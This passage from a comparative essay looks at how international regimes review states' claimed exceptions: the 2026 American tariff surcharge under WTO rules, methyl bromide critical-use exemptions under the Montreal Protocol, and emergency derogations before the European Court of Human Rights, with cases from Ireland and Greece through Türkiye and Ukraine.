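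The WTO procedure was too slow for a measure this short. It allows four months before consultations begin, and the American statute allows a surcharge for only about five months. A government can therefore meet every deadline and still end its surcharge before the committee reports.

Without the time limit, members might have pressed their case further, and the Indian precedent would have let them ask for a panel. But India lost its case when the Appellate Body could still hear appeals. Because it no longer can, the United States could have appealed a panel's ruling and kept the surcharge, as it had kept its steel tariffs.

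The limit did not restore the lower tariffs, though. On 24 July the administration imposed duties of 10 or 12.5 percent on goods from 60 trading partners that supply about 99.4 percent of American imports, with exceptions for some products and countries. It now relied on Section 301 of the same act, arguing that those partners had failed to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such bans, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). The administration thus used two unrelated problems, a payments emergency and a failure to police forced labour, to justify nearly the same tariff on nearly the same imports.

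The administration had planned the replacement from the start. White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* describes the surcharge as a short-term measure, announced with plans for Section 301 investigations. In *Opening Statement by Ambassador Greer Before the Senate Finance Committee*, the US trade representative said that the national emergency of the trade deficit and weakened industry still existed, "and so our policy remains the same". This is strong evidence that the payments claim was not the main reason for the tariff, even if officials sincerely worried about the deficit. The time limit did force the administration to investigate and give a new justification, which opponents can now test separately.

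### Permission to use methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds, worms and fungi. Growers inject it into soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes, and millers have used it to clear insects from their buildings. It also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to reduce their production and imports to 30 percent of the 1991 level in 2003 and to zero in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015.

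The protocol allows continued supply for uses that the parties agree are critical. In 1997 they decided what a state has to establish:

- Losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market.
- Users have no technically and economically feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment.
- Users are doing what they feasibly can to reduce the amount they need and the amount that escapes.
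- Existing stocks cannot meet the need.
- The state is making an appropriate effort to develop substitutes and get them approved.

These exemptions differ from an ordinary escape clause because a state applies for them in advance, to meet a need it can foresee. In the United States, users apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The government reviews the applications and nominates some to the parties. After the parties approve an amount, EPA issues a rule that allows production. Each round can take up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

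The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee assesses the nominations between those steps. It publishes interim recommendations, such as the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), so a government can supply more evidence before the parties meet. The committee can recommend all, part or none of a request. The parties make the final decision, nearly always by consensus.

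Much of the assessment is arithmetic. Suppose a government requests 300 tonnes to treat 1,000 hectares at 300 kilograms a hectare. The committee might find that growers on 100 hectares could use another fumigant and that the rest could manage with 200 kilograms a hectare under plastic film that traps the gas, and so recommend 180 tonnes. The government can dispute either assumption, but field trials can test both. Economic feasibility is harder to assess, since a substitute may work well and still make a farm unprofitable.

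Prior approval would come too late in a sudden outbreak of pests, so the parties let a state use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the protocol's secretariat. Experts review the case afterwards. Twenty tonnes is about 0.2 percent of what the parties approved for American growers and millers in 2005, so a false claim of emergency could do little damage.

### American requests and existing stocks

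For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States initially requested about 39 percent of its 1991 consumption. It had been allowed only 30 percent in each of the two previous years, so full approval would have let supply rise just as the ban began. European and developing countries objected, and the parties failed to agree at their annual meeting in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March.

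There they approved American use equal to about 35 percent of the 1991 level but limited new production and imports to 30 percent, so the rest had to come from stocks. A supplementary approval later raised the total to 37 percent.

American companies held stocks of methyl bromide from before the ban. EPA at first treated the total as confidential business information, so other governments were deciding on new production without knowing how much the United States already had. Figures EPA later released showed that the stocks were larger than the entire exemption for the first year.

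| Year | Approved for American critical uses, tonnes | Share of 1991 level | American stocks from before the ban at start of year, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% | 13,000 |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% | 7,700 |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% | 4,300 |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% | 1,800 |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% | 600 |

These figures do not prove the requests were false. The stocks belonged to private companies, which could sell them to other users, and EPA wanted a reserve in case a factory stopped production. But the criteria allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient, and a strict reading would have allowed little of it in 2005.

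The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in an American court that EPA's rule for 2005 allowed new production in breach of the parties' decisions. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2006, holding that those decisions were international commitments and not law that American courts could enforce. Other governments could still approve a smaller allowance for the United States the following year, and they continued to require it to draw part of its allowance from stocks.

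American exemptions fell to about 235 tonnes for 2016, nearly all of it for strawberries, and the United States requested none for 2017. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* shows that ginger, tobacco, golf courses, cocoa beans and pistachios had dropped off the American list by then. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the parties permitted one category of use in Canada for 2025, and Canada promised not to request any for 2026.

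The parties usually approved most of what the United States requested, so the decline came mainly from smaller requests. Better substitutes probably explain much of the decline. The yearly review may also have contributed, because a government that expected to justify the same use again the next year had a reason to press its growers to switch. The totals alone do not show how much each factor contributed.

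The ban also exempts fumigation to stop pests from crossing borders, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use, which needs no approval from the parties. This fumigation has used roughly 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year worldwide, more than the largest American critical-use exemption. The United States has counted some fumigation of strawberry nurseries as quarantine use, while Canada sought yearly approval for its own strawberry plants. The fall in critical uses therefore overstates how far countries stopped using methyl bromide. Similarly, compensated tariff escapes under the old GATT fell partly because countries moved to export restraints.

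### Who has to wait

Delay hurts a government seeking a methyl bromide exemption but helps one restricting imports under GATT. A state may not produce or import methyl bromide for a critical use until the parties approve that use, so a government that wants an exemption has a strong incentive to supply data and compromise. Under GATT, a state restricts imports first and keeps the restriction while the committee deliberates. The need for consensus also favors the state only under GATT. The United States needed other governments' agreement to obtain methyl bromide in 2005, but in 2026 it could have blocked any adverse conclusion about its surcharge.

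GATT could hardly adopt the methyl bromide procedure, because growers can forecast next year's planting, whereas a country in a payments crisis may have only weeks to act. In 1991 India's reserves would have paid for less than a month of imports, and even a quick committee might have answered too late. A small allowance without prior approval, like the 20 tonnes of methyl bromide, might suit payments crises better. A state could restrict imports at once for a few weeks, but would need the committee's consent to continue. Countries in real trouble could then act in time, and delay would harm those with weak claims instead.

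The Indian case suggests that experts can judge economies, not just pesticides, since the panel had a suitable measure, reserves, and the Fund gave it a clear answer. Article XII names the same measure for developed countries. But in 2026 the United States preferred a different one, and the committee had no power to insist on reserves before the surcharge expired.

Substitutes also make a claim easier to reject. Once strawberry growers in one region manage without methyl bromide, growers elsewhere find it harder to claim they need it. A government with a payments deficit also has alternatives to import restrictions. The Fund named new exchange rates in 1971 and a smaller budget deficit in 2026. But a technical committee can show that another fumigant works without advising a government on taxes and spending. The Fund can recommend higher taxes or lower spending, but a country that isn't borrowing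 from it can ignore the advice.

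## Emergency derogations before the Strasbourg court: Ireland, Greece and the United Kingdom

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government first decides for itself whether bombings or riots threaten the life of the nation, and acts at once. Judges may review the decision later if someone brings a case. Nobody can measure such a threat the way specialists can test whether strawberry growers need methyl bromide or the IMF can count a country's reserves.

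Until 1998 complaints went first to the European Commission of Human Rights (separate from the EU's European Commission), which investigated the facts and gave an opinion. Some cases then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and others to the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of representatives of the member governments.

### The terms of Article 15

A state may rely on Article 15 only in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with its other obligations under international law.

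Some rights apply even in an emergency. No state may torture people, enslave them, or punish them for something that was not a crime when they did it. The right to life also applies, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. Later protocols give the same protection to the abolition of the death penalty and the ban on trying someone twice for the same offence.

The state must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe informed of its measures and the reasons for them, and report when they end. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the notice can follow the measures. The court has accepted a delay of twelve days, while the Commission found three months too long. The Secretary General passes the notice on to the other states but does not approve or reject it. A state that gives no official and public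 notice cannot rely on Article 15.

A government does not admit a violation by filing a notice of derogation. It usually writes that its measures "may" involve one. When a case arrives, the court first asks whether the measure breaks the Convention's ordinary rules, and examines the derogation only if it does.

Article 15 has no maximum duration and no waiting period, so it lacks two of the checks that the WTO added to safeguards.

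### Why other states cannot charge for it

A state that derogates owes the other parties no compensation, and they could not usefully rebalance by suspending obligations in return. If Britain stopped bringing terrorism suspects promptly before a judge, Denmark could suspend the same right for suspects in Denmark, but this would hurt people in Denmark and put no pressure on the British government. The EU's threatened duties on American citrus fruit, by contrast, would have hurt growers whose votes the American president wanted. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, the court described the Convention as more than a set of reciprocal promises between states.

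Other states also have little reason to complain, so most cases come from individuals, who can win damages if the derogation fails or the state never made one. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, notes that Britain settled hundreds of claims after the court ruled against its detentions in Iraq, for which it had not derogated.

Under the Convention, only a government whose derogation fails the test is liable for damages of this kind, whereas Rosendorff and Milner's scheme makes every government that uses an escape clause pay. The Convention's deterrent therefore depends on whether reviewers can recognise a false or exaggerated claim.

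### Lawless and the meaning of an emergency

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961) concerned a young builder's labourer from Dublin. He admitted having joined the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland, but said he had left in 1956. The Irish government held him without trial in a military camp from July to December 1957. Article 5 of the Convention required the government to bring him before a judge. It did not, so the detention was unlawful unless Article 15 excused it.

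The court defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It found one in Ireland because a secret army was using violence from Irish territory, its raids into Northern Ireland endangered relations with Britain, and attacks had been increasing since the autumn of 1956. In early July 1957, an ambush near the border killed a policeman eight days before Northern Ireland's annual Orange processions, a dangerous date for public order.

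The court read the definition of an emergency generously. It acknowledged that Irish public institutions were working more or less normally, and asked only whether the government had "reasonably deduced" that there was an emergency.

The Court looked more closely at whether Ireland needed to detain people without trial. Lawless argued that the government could have relied on ordinary, special or military courts. The judges answered that the IRA's secrecy and the fear it created made it very hard to collect enough evidence for a conviction. They added that sealing the border would have burdened the whole population.

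The safeguards also counted in Ireland's favour. Parliament received regular reports and could cancel the detention powers by a simple resolution. A panel of two judges and an army officer could order a detainee's release. The government had publicly promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law, and it released Lawless as soon as he gave that undertaking. The promise made detention less useful for removing peaceful opponents, but it also pressured people who had done nothing wrong to sign an undertaking.

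### The Greek colonels' emergency

Greek army officers seized power on 21 April 1967, five weeks before a general election. They suspended much of the constitution and told the Secretary General that internal dangers threatened public order and the security of the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the Commission in September, although the coup had not harmed them.

The Greek government first argued that the Commission could not review the acts of a revolutionary government. It also claimed a "margin of appreciation", the latitude the Strasbourg institutions give governments to use their own judgment. The Commission accepted that the margin existed but agreed to hear the case.

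A sub-commission took evidence, and its report, the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*, sets out four requirements for an emergency:

- It is actual or imminent.
- It affects the whole nation.
- It threatens the continued organised life of the community.
- It is so exceptional that the restrictions the Convention allows in normal times are plainly inadequate.

The word "imminent" came from the authentic French text of the Lawless judgment and is missing from the English one. El Zeidy, in *The ECHR and States of Emergency*, points out that the Commission had already used it in its 1959 opinion on Lawless. The word mattered a great deal in the Greek case, because the colonels mainly claimed to have prevented a future disaster.

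The sub-commission also put the burden of proof on Greece, subject to the margin of appreciation. In the hats case under GATT, by contrast, the working party had given the United States the benefit of the doubt.

Greece claimed that Communists were about to take power by force. The sub-commission heard witnesses for months, including in Athens, and found that the arms caches the government described were negligible in size and quality. An alleged Communist plan of action provided for force only in certain situations, such as a rigged election. Because the Greek government had full access to police and intelligence files, the sub-commission treated the little evidence the government produced as a sign that there was no more to find.

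Greece also claimed that public order was collapsing. Official records covered five demonstrations in Athens that April, two of which turned violent. The worse one injured 51 policemen and 17 demonstrators, but the police dispersed all five without using firearms or calling in the army. The government submitted a list of 23 strikes and stoppages, only two of which lasted more than two days.

The third claim was that the coming election would produce a Communist-dominated government. The sub-commission did not think this likely. It added that the army had rounded up large numbers of Communists so quickly on the day of the coup that they could hardly have been ready for organised action.

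The colonels argued that the danger continued after the coup, and a security official listed 48 bombs placed in the Athens area by March 1969. Twenty-nine had exploded, and one had killed a woman. But the new prime minister had declared the same month that the country was completely secure. The full Commission concluded in November 1969 that Article 15 had not justified the measures in 1967 and still did not.

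The reviewers had an unusual advantage in the Greek case, because in most emergencies the people who know the secret files still work for the government claiming one. The prime minister whom the colonels overthrew and his ministers for defence and public order all testified that there had been no emergency. They had seen the police reports that any Greek government would see, and they had strong reason to contradict the new one.

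Greece called the Commission's report "null and void" in December 1969 and then gave notice that it was leaving both the Convention and the Council of Europe, according to the Council's *Resolution DH (70) 1* (1970). The Committee of Ministers nevertheless found violations of nine articles of the Convention, including the ban on torture, and of one article in a protocol. It voted 15 to none to publish the report, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Greece Denounced For Torture*. Greece rejoined in November 1974, after the dictatorship had fallen.

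The European Commission of Human Rights found that Greece's claimed emergency was false, but it took two years and could not make the colonels restore anyone's rights. The colonels seem to have valued membership of the Council of Europe so little that they would rather leave than meet any serious demand.

### Northern Ireland and the margin of appreciation

In 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to intern suspected terrorists without trial. Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom, and the court ruled on it in 1978. Neither government denied that there was an emergency. The court accepted that a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the nation, and that internment was within the limits of Article 15.

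The judgment became the main authority for the margin of appreciation. The court reasoned that national authorities are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment" and so are better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and what measures it requires. The margin is wide, but the court can still rule that a state has gone further than the crisis strictly required. It judges the measures mainly by what the government knew at the time.

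Britain lost on one point, its interrogators' use of the "five techniques" (hooding, forced standing against a wall, loud noise, and deprivation of sleep and of food and drink). The Commission called this torture and the court called it inhuman treatment, but no emergency could excuse either. A right that no state can suspend is a strong check on excuses because judges can enforce it without deciding whether the government told the truth about the danger.

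Britain lifted its derogation in 1984. It then let police hold terrorism suspects for 48 hours, and for five more days with a minister's permission. In *Brogan* (1988), the court ruled that holding people for four to six days without bringing them before a judge violated Article 5. Britain kept the power and derogated again.

In *Brannigan and McBride* (1993), two detainees argued that this derogation was a response to the defeat in *Brogan*, not to an emergency. The timing supported their argument, since the security situation had not suddenly worsened when the court decided *Brogan*. But the detention power dated from the 1970s, and the court accepted that it was a genuine response to terrorism that had never stopped. The court upheld detention for up to seven days, noting that detainees could challenge the lawfulness of their arrest in court and had a right to see a lawyer after 48 hours,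 and that Parliament regularly reviewed the law.

The ruling shows how a government can use an escape clause to keep a practice that a court has just condemned. This is not necessarily opportunistic, because a government that sincerely believed its law was compatible with the Convention had no reason to derogate until it learned otherwise. But judges cannot easily tell such a government from one that only wanted to keep a convenient power.

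### Real emergencies, excessive measures

Zeki Aksoy's case, decided in 1996, came from south-east Turkey, where the government was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed Kurdish group. The court accepted that there was an emergency there, but ruled that it did not require security forces to hold Aksoy for at least fourteen days without bringing him before a judge. Unlike the detainees in *Brannigan*, he had no access to a lawyer and no realistic way to challenge his detention. The court also found that his interrogators had tortured him, which showed why these safeguards mattered.

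*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned a law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that let Britain indefinitely detain without trial foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. The detainees went first to the British courts. Eight of the nine judges who heard their appeal in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the government's view that there was an emergency. Lord Hoffmann, the ninth, did not think that terrorist violence, however serious, threatened the life of the nation.

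The House of Lords still ruled in 2004 that the law was disproportionate. The government could hardly claim that the danger required it to detain foreign suspects indefinitely when the law did not cover British citizens who could pose the same threat. The law also allowed the foreign suspects to leave Britain, and they could have continued their activities from abroad.

Five years later the Strasbourg court agreed on both points. It held that a state need not wait for disaster before acting, and noted the London bombings of July 2005, more than three years after the derogation. On the detention law, it said it would depart from the conclusion of a country's highest court only if that court had misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable result. Deference to national authorities therefore worked against the British government, because its own judges had already ruled against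 it.

### Why judges test the measure

| Case | Claimed emergency | Did the reviewers accept it? | Did the measures pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless (1961) | IRA raids across the border | Yes | Yes |
| Greek case (1969) | Communist threat and public disorder | No | No |
| Ireland v. United Kingdom (1978) | Terrorism in Northern Ireland | Yes | Internment did; interrogation methods did not |
| Brannigan and McBride (1993) | Terrorism in Northern Ireland | Yes | Yes |
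| Aksoy (1996) | PKK violence | Yes | No |
| A. and Others (2009) | Threat from al-Qaeda | Yes | No |
| Dareskizb v. Armenia (2021) | Protests after an election | No | Not examined |

In its guide, the European Court of Human Rights gives only two examples of rejected emergencies, Greece and Armenia. The Armenian government declared a state of emergency in the capital in March 2008 during protests over an election, and its derogation lasted less than three weeks. A newspaper publisher later complained, and thirteen years after the derogation the court held that the government had not shown that the protests, even if violent, threatened the life of the nation.

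In both countries the government had acted against political opponents around an election. Such an emergency is easier to doubt, because the government has another motive for declaring it, which is to stay in office. Bombing campaigns are harder to dismiss, and in the early cases from Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey nobody disputed that the emergency existed.

Testing the measure also requires less secret information than assessing the threat. A judge must rely heavily on intelligence reports to estimate how likely a terrorist attack is, but can see from a statute's text that it covers only foreigners, and from custody records how long police held someone. If the measure does not fit the danger the government describes, it is excessive whether or not the government described the danger honestly. The WTO's parallelism test for safeguards works similarly.

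Under this approach, a government that exaggerates an emergency will probably satisfy the court if its measures are moderate and detainees have lawyers and regular reviews of their detention. Each detainee suffers less harm, but the government still obtains powers it should not have.

### The charge of extreme deference

Wallace accuses the court of "extreme deference" to governments. He argues that it barely examines the threats they describe, overlooks late and vague notices, and accepts emergencies of any length. He compiled a list of every derogation up to September 2020 and found that they lasted 1,437 days on average, about four years. Britain's first derogation for Northern Ireland lasted 11,025 days.

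A few very long derogations pull the average up. France's derogation after the Paris attacks of 2015 lasted 719 days, while one of Georgia's lasted ten days. Wallace also counts from a state's first emergency measures, which in colonial Malaya began in 1948, before the Convention existed.

The Northern Irish figure of 11,025 days is more troubling. Britain lifted the derogation in 1984, so it must have begun in the mid-1950s. Ireland ended the derogation at issue in *Lawless* in March 1962, when the IRA's border campaign was over. Britain kept its own through the much quieter years that followed, until large-scale violence broke out in 1969. The court could not have objected during those years unless someone brought it a case. But an expiry date would have forced Britain to justify the derogation again.

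The court has declined to require that an emergency be temporary, observing in *A. and Others* that its case law had never explicitly done so. However, it said in *Brannigan* that a state must keep the need for its measures under constant review. The length of an emergency can also affect whether a measure is proportionate.

The court has also been lenient about notices. The Isle of Man, a British dependency, adopted detention powers in December 1990 that required a derogation. Britain registered the notice almost eight years later and suffered no consequences.

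Wallace wants a new protocol to the Convention that would make emergency measures expire on a fixed date and require an independent body in each country to review the threat and the response. The Strasbourg court would check that these national reviews took place and were adequate. A state would also have to name the articles it was derogating from, and a late notice would itself violate the Convention.

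MacDonald and Mangan had proposed that the court give an advisory opinion before a state adopts its measures, a mild form of prior approval. Wallace doubts that a government in a crisis would ask for such an opinion. Measures that look reasonable on paper can also be abusive in practice, and an early endorsement might discourage victims from complaining or lead the court to dismiss valid cases.

### The case for deference

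Governments sometimes have good evidence of a threat that they cannot publish without exposing an informant. A foreign court that insisted on seeing such evidence might reject a true claim because the government withheld it. In *A. and Others*, a specialised British tribunal had examined the secret evidence, so the Strasbourg court could rely partly on its judgment.

Wallace's answer to secrecy draws on a case about the Katyn massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. Russia refused to give the court a classified decision ending an investigation into the killings. The court ruled against Russia because Russian judges had never weighed the need for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. It did not decide for itself whether the secrecy was justified. Wallace suggests that the court could treat emergencies the same way, deferring to a government only if an independent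 domestic body had tested its claim.

Elected governments also have to answer for the consequences of the court's rulings. If the court forbids a measure and a bomb then kills fifty people, voters will blame their ministers and cannot vote out the judges. This supports a wide margin for a government that faces free elections and a critical parliament, as Ireland's did in 1957, but not for the Greek colonels, who had cancelled the election. The case law has no separate rule for governments that do not face free elections, but *Lawless* and the Greek case are consistent with one.

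The court also depends on states to carry out its judgments. Britain had already responded to *Brogan* by derogating, and a second defeat in *Brannigan* would have forced it to change its law or openly defy the court. It is unknown which it would have chosen. Greece left the Convention after losing, but the colonels had seized power by force, so their reaction is a poor guide to what an elected British government would have done.

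Strict review can also lead governments to avoid the clause. After the House of Lords ruled against indefinite detention, Britain introduced control orders in 2005 without derogating. These orders could impose long curfews, electronic tags and forced relocation. British judges held that an 18-hour curfew deprived a person of liberty, but later said that a 16-hour curfew would do so only if other conditions were unusually destructive of normal life. Wallace cites critics who call this a "covert derogation" because Britain adopted exceptional measures by narrowing the ordinary meaning of liberty. This resembles the move from safeguards to other GATT articles.

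Control orders were still milder than indefinite detention in prison, and Britain switched to them four years before Strasbourg ruled. National courts may therefore be the best reviewers of an emergency. They can act sooner and arrange to see secret evidence, and a government cannot easily dismiss them as foreign. But they need to be independent of the government whose claim they are reviewing, and the Greek colonels had dismissed thirty judges and prosecutors.

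## Türkiye after the 2016 coup attempt and Ukraine at war

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. Aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The coup had failed by morning. Within a day the authorities had suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, far more than the thirty the Greek colonels had dismissed.

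The Strasbourg court has never doubted that Türkiye faced an emergency, but it had difficulty deciding whether the government used particular measures to respond to the coup attempt or to take advantage of it. Ukraine, which has derogated since 2015 because of Russian aggression, also faces an obvious emergency, but it has told other states much more than Türkiye did about what it is suspending.

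### Two years of emergency rule

The Turkish government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States whose movement ran schools and had many supporters in the civil service. The movement denies any part in the coup attempt. President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency on 20 July, and Türkiye notified the Council of Europe the next day. Parliament renewed the emergency every three months until it lapsed in July 2018. Within days, a new law kept some of the powers, including the power to dismiss officials, for three more years.

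During the emergency, the cabinet could legislate by decree, and it used decrees to dismiss about 125,000 public employees, mostly by naming them in attached lists. The UN human rights office counted nearly 160,000 arrests in the first 18 months. Prosecutions continued long after the emergency ended. More than 126,000 people have been convicted over alleged links to the movement, and 11,085 were still in prison in June 2026, according to Justice Ministry figures cited in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*. The center is an advocacy group founded by exiled Turkish journalists.

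### Back to the Turkish courts

Applicants must normally try every effective remedy in their own country before the Strasbourg court will hear them. This requirement, called exhaustion, gives national judges a chance to correct the violation and, if they don't, leaves the court with a record of the facts.

In November 2016 the European Court of Human Rights rejected an application from Zeynep Mercan, a judge detained after the coup attempt, because she had not first gone to the Turkish Constitutional Court. She had argued that the Constitutional Court could not be impartial when the authorities had just arrested two of its members.

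Dismissed officials had no obvious way to challenge their dismissals, because Turkish courts said they could not review decrees with the force of law. In January 2017 the government created a seven-member inquiry commission to review them, as the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers had suggested. That June, in *Köksal*, the European Court of Human Rights told a dismissed teacher to apply to the commission. If it turned him down, he could go to the administrative courts, then the Constitutional Court, and only then return to the European Court.

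The commission did not begin accepting applications until the following month, so the court was judging it by its design. The court left open the possibility of changing its mind. By January 2023 the commission had decided some 127,000 applications and accepted about 18,000, or one in seven. Applicants it rejected could then go to court. In late 2025 the European Court of Human Rights announced a special filing procedure for complaints from officials dismissed between 2016 and 2018 because it had received so many, according to *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 'ByLock' cases* by MLSA, a Turkish group that defends journalists in court.

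### Accepting the emergency, rejecting the detentions

The cases of detained journalists reached judgment sooner. Police arrested the columnists Şahin Alpay and Mehmet Hasan Altan in the summer and early autumn of 2016, and prosecutors accused them of helping to overthrow the constitutional order. In January 2018 the Constitutional Court found that their detention violated their rights to liberty and free expression, but the trial courts refused to release them.

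The European Court of Human Rights ruled two months later. *Sahin Alpay v. Turkey* (2018), the court's summary of both cases, records that it accepted the derogation as justified, then examined the detentions separately and found that they violated both rights. As in *A. and Others*, the judges could rely on the country's highest court, which had already found the evidence too weak. Alpay had left prison for house arrest a few days before the judgment, and Altan was released in June.

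The court was more lenient about the time the Constitutional Court had taken, 16 months for Alpay and 14 for Altan. It accepted both delays because the emergency had raised new and complex questions. It also still required detainees to use the Constitutional Court as a remedy, even though lower courts had just ignored the Constitutional Court's ruling. According to LawEuro's *Derogation in time of emergency (Article 15)*, the court reserved the right to reconsider, in which case the government would have to show that the remedy worked in practice.

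Later cases produced a simpler way to separate emergency measures from abuse. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025) describes several people whom Turkish judges had detained under an ordinary provision of criminal procedure. The provision required facts supporting a strong suspicion, and Türkiye had not changed it during the emergency. The derogation therefore could not excuse detaining someone without such facts, because doing so was not an emergency measure. Judges can apply this test by comparing the law before and after the emergency began, without seeing intelligence reports.

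The court also distinguished between dismissing officials quickly and denying them proper judicial review. Hamit Pişkin lost his job at a public development agency eleven days after the coup attempt. In 2020 the court said it could accept a simplified procedure for immediately dismissing officials who were clearly involved in the coup. But the decree did not stop the Turkish courts from seriously examining Pişkin's arguments, and the court held that the derogation did not cover their failure to do so.

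Article 18 of the Convention also addresses a government's motives, by forbidding a state to use a permitted restriction for any purpose other than those the Convention allows. Osman Kavala, a businessman who had set up many civil society groups, has been in detention since October 2017. The government accused him of involvement in the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and the coup attempt. In 2019 the court found that the real purpose of detaining him was to silence him.

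### Yalçınkaya and the cases behind it

The government dismissed Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, by decree, and police arrested him in September 2016. A Turkish court convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because he had allegedly used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. It also cited his account at a bank linked to the Gülen movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, all of which were legal at the time.

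In September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, its panel of 17 judges for the most important cases, found violations of the right to a fair trial, freedom of association and the ban on punishment without law. Turkish courts had treated use of the ByLock app as almost automatic proof of guilt, without establishing what each person knew or intended. The ban on punishment without law applies even in an emergency, so Türkiye's derogation was no defence to that part of the case. About 8,500 similar applications were already pending, and the Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users.

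The table gives the time from the disputed act to the first Strasbourg judgment that found a violation, rounded to the nearest month.

| Applicant | What the authorities did | Judgment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay | Detained him, July 2016 | March 2018 | 1 year 8 months |
| Kavala | Detained him, October 2017 | December 2019 | 2 years 2 months |
| Pişkin | Dismissed him, July 2016 | December 2020 | 4 years 5 months |
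| Yalçınkaya | Arrested him, September 2016 | September 2023 | 7 years |
| Yasak | Convicted him, February 2018 | May 2026 | 8 years 3 months |

Only the first of these judgments came while the emergency was in force. Applicants must first exhaust domestic remedies, which explains part of the delay. Yalçınkaya spent about three and a half years in the Turkish system before applying to Strasbourg in March 2020, then waited about as long again for the court's judgment. The whole process took far longer than the twenty months of the American steel tariffs.

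Şaban Yasak waited even longer because the court reversed itself. He had supervised students in the movement's educational network between 2011 and 2014. A smaller panel unanimously found no violation in 2024, but in *Yasak* the Grand Chamber reversed that decision because Turkish courts had not shown that he knew about or shared any terrorist aim. Seven of the 17 judges dissented on this point. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) explains that they thought the majority was reweighing the evidence as if it were another appeal court.

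Once it had a leading judgment, the court dealt with similar cases in bulk. It found violations for 239 applicants in July 2025, for 2,420 more in three judgments that December, and for another 893 on a single day in June 2026. But it awarded these 893 applicants nothing for their suffering. By 11 votes to 6, it also refused Yasak such an award for his conviction, because the majority thought a retrial was the better remedy. Damages are one of the few consequences a government faces when its derogation fails, and Türkiye largely avoided them in the biggest group of cases.

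### What Türkiye did after losing

Turkish law allows retrials after a Strasbourg judgment, and the courts have granted most requests. By October 2026, the applicants in the four judgments of 2025 had made 1,598 requests, and courts had accepted 1,499. Only 24 of those cases had ended in a final acquittal, and the others were still before trial or appeal courts, according to government figures in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). The judgments were at most 15 months old, so the figures are better evidence of slow compliance than of refusal.

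The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, has been fairly mild about these convictions. In June 2025 it welcomed examples of Turkish courts, particularly the Court of Cassation, properly examining intent, and it gave Türkiye a year to report back (Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers' *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025)). In December 2026 it again called on Türkiye to correct how its courts handle such cases.

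Kavala's case is closer to open defiance. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that Türkiye had broken its duty to obey the 2019 judgment by not releasing him. By then, a Turkish court had sentenced him to life imprisonment. In August 2026 the European Court ruled for the third time, by 15 votes to 2, declaring his conviction null and void under the Convention and calling for his release at the earliest possible date (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). Three weeks later he was still in detention, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers gave Türkiye until mid-October to explain how it would release him (*Kavala v. Türkiye*, 2026).

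### Ukraine's notices since 2015

Ukraine first derogated on 5 June 2015, more than a year after Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the east. The notice concerned the Donetsk and Luhansk regions and covered the rights to liberty, a fair trial, private life and an effective remedy. It also explained the laws behind the derogation. One let the authorities hold terrorism suspects in those regions for up to 30 days without a judge's order, and another let prosecutors use some of judges' powers where courts had stopped working. Ukraine later sent lists of the towns and villages it did not control.

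After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine declared martial law and extended the derogation to the whole country. The new notices covered many more rights, including free expression, assembly, property, free movement and free elections.

On 4 April 2024 Ukraine withdrew part of the derogation. According to the Council of Europe's *Note of Information* (2024), it no longer covered forced labour, freedom of religion, the right to an effective remedy, the ban on discrimination, or limits on the political activity of foreigners. The derogation still covered private life, expression, assembly and movement, among other rights. According to UNN's *Ukraine informed the Council of Europe about a partial derogation*, the notice described powers to restrict people's movement, inspect their belongings and take property for the state's needs. It was Ukraine's twentieth notice since 2015.

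Ukraine has not withdrawn the rest. Its martial law expires after 90 days unless the president issues a new decree and parliament approves it, whereas Article 15 sets no time limit. Ukraine generally sends a new notice after each extension. The Dutch Treaty Database, which reproduces the notices, includes one from May 2026 reporting an extension from 4 May.

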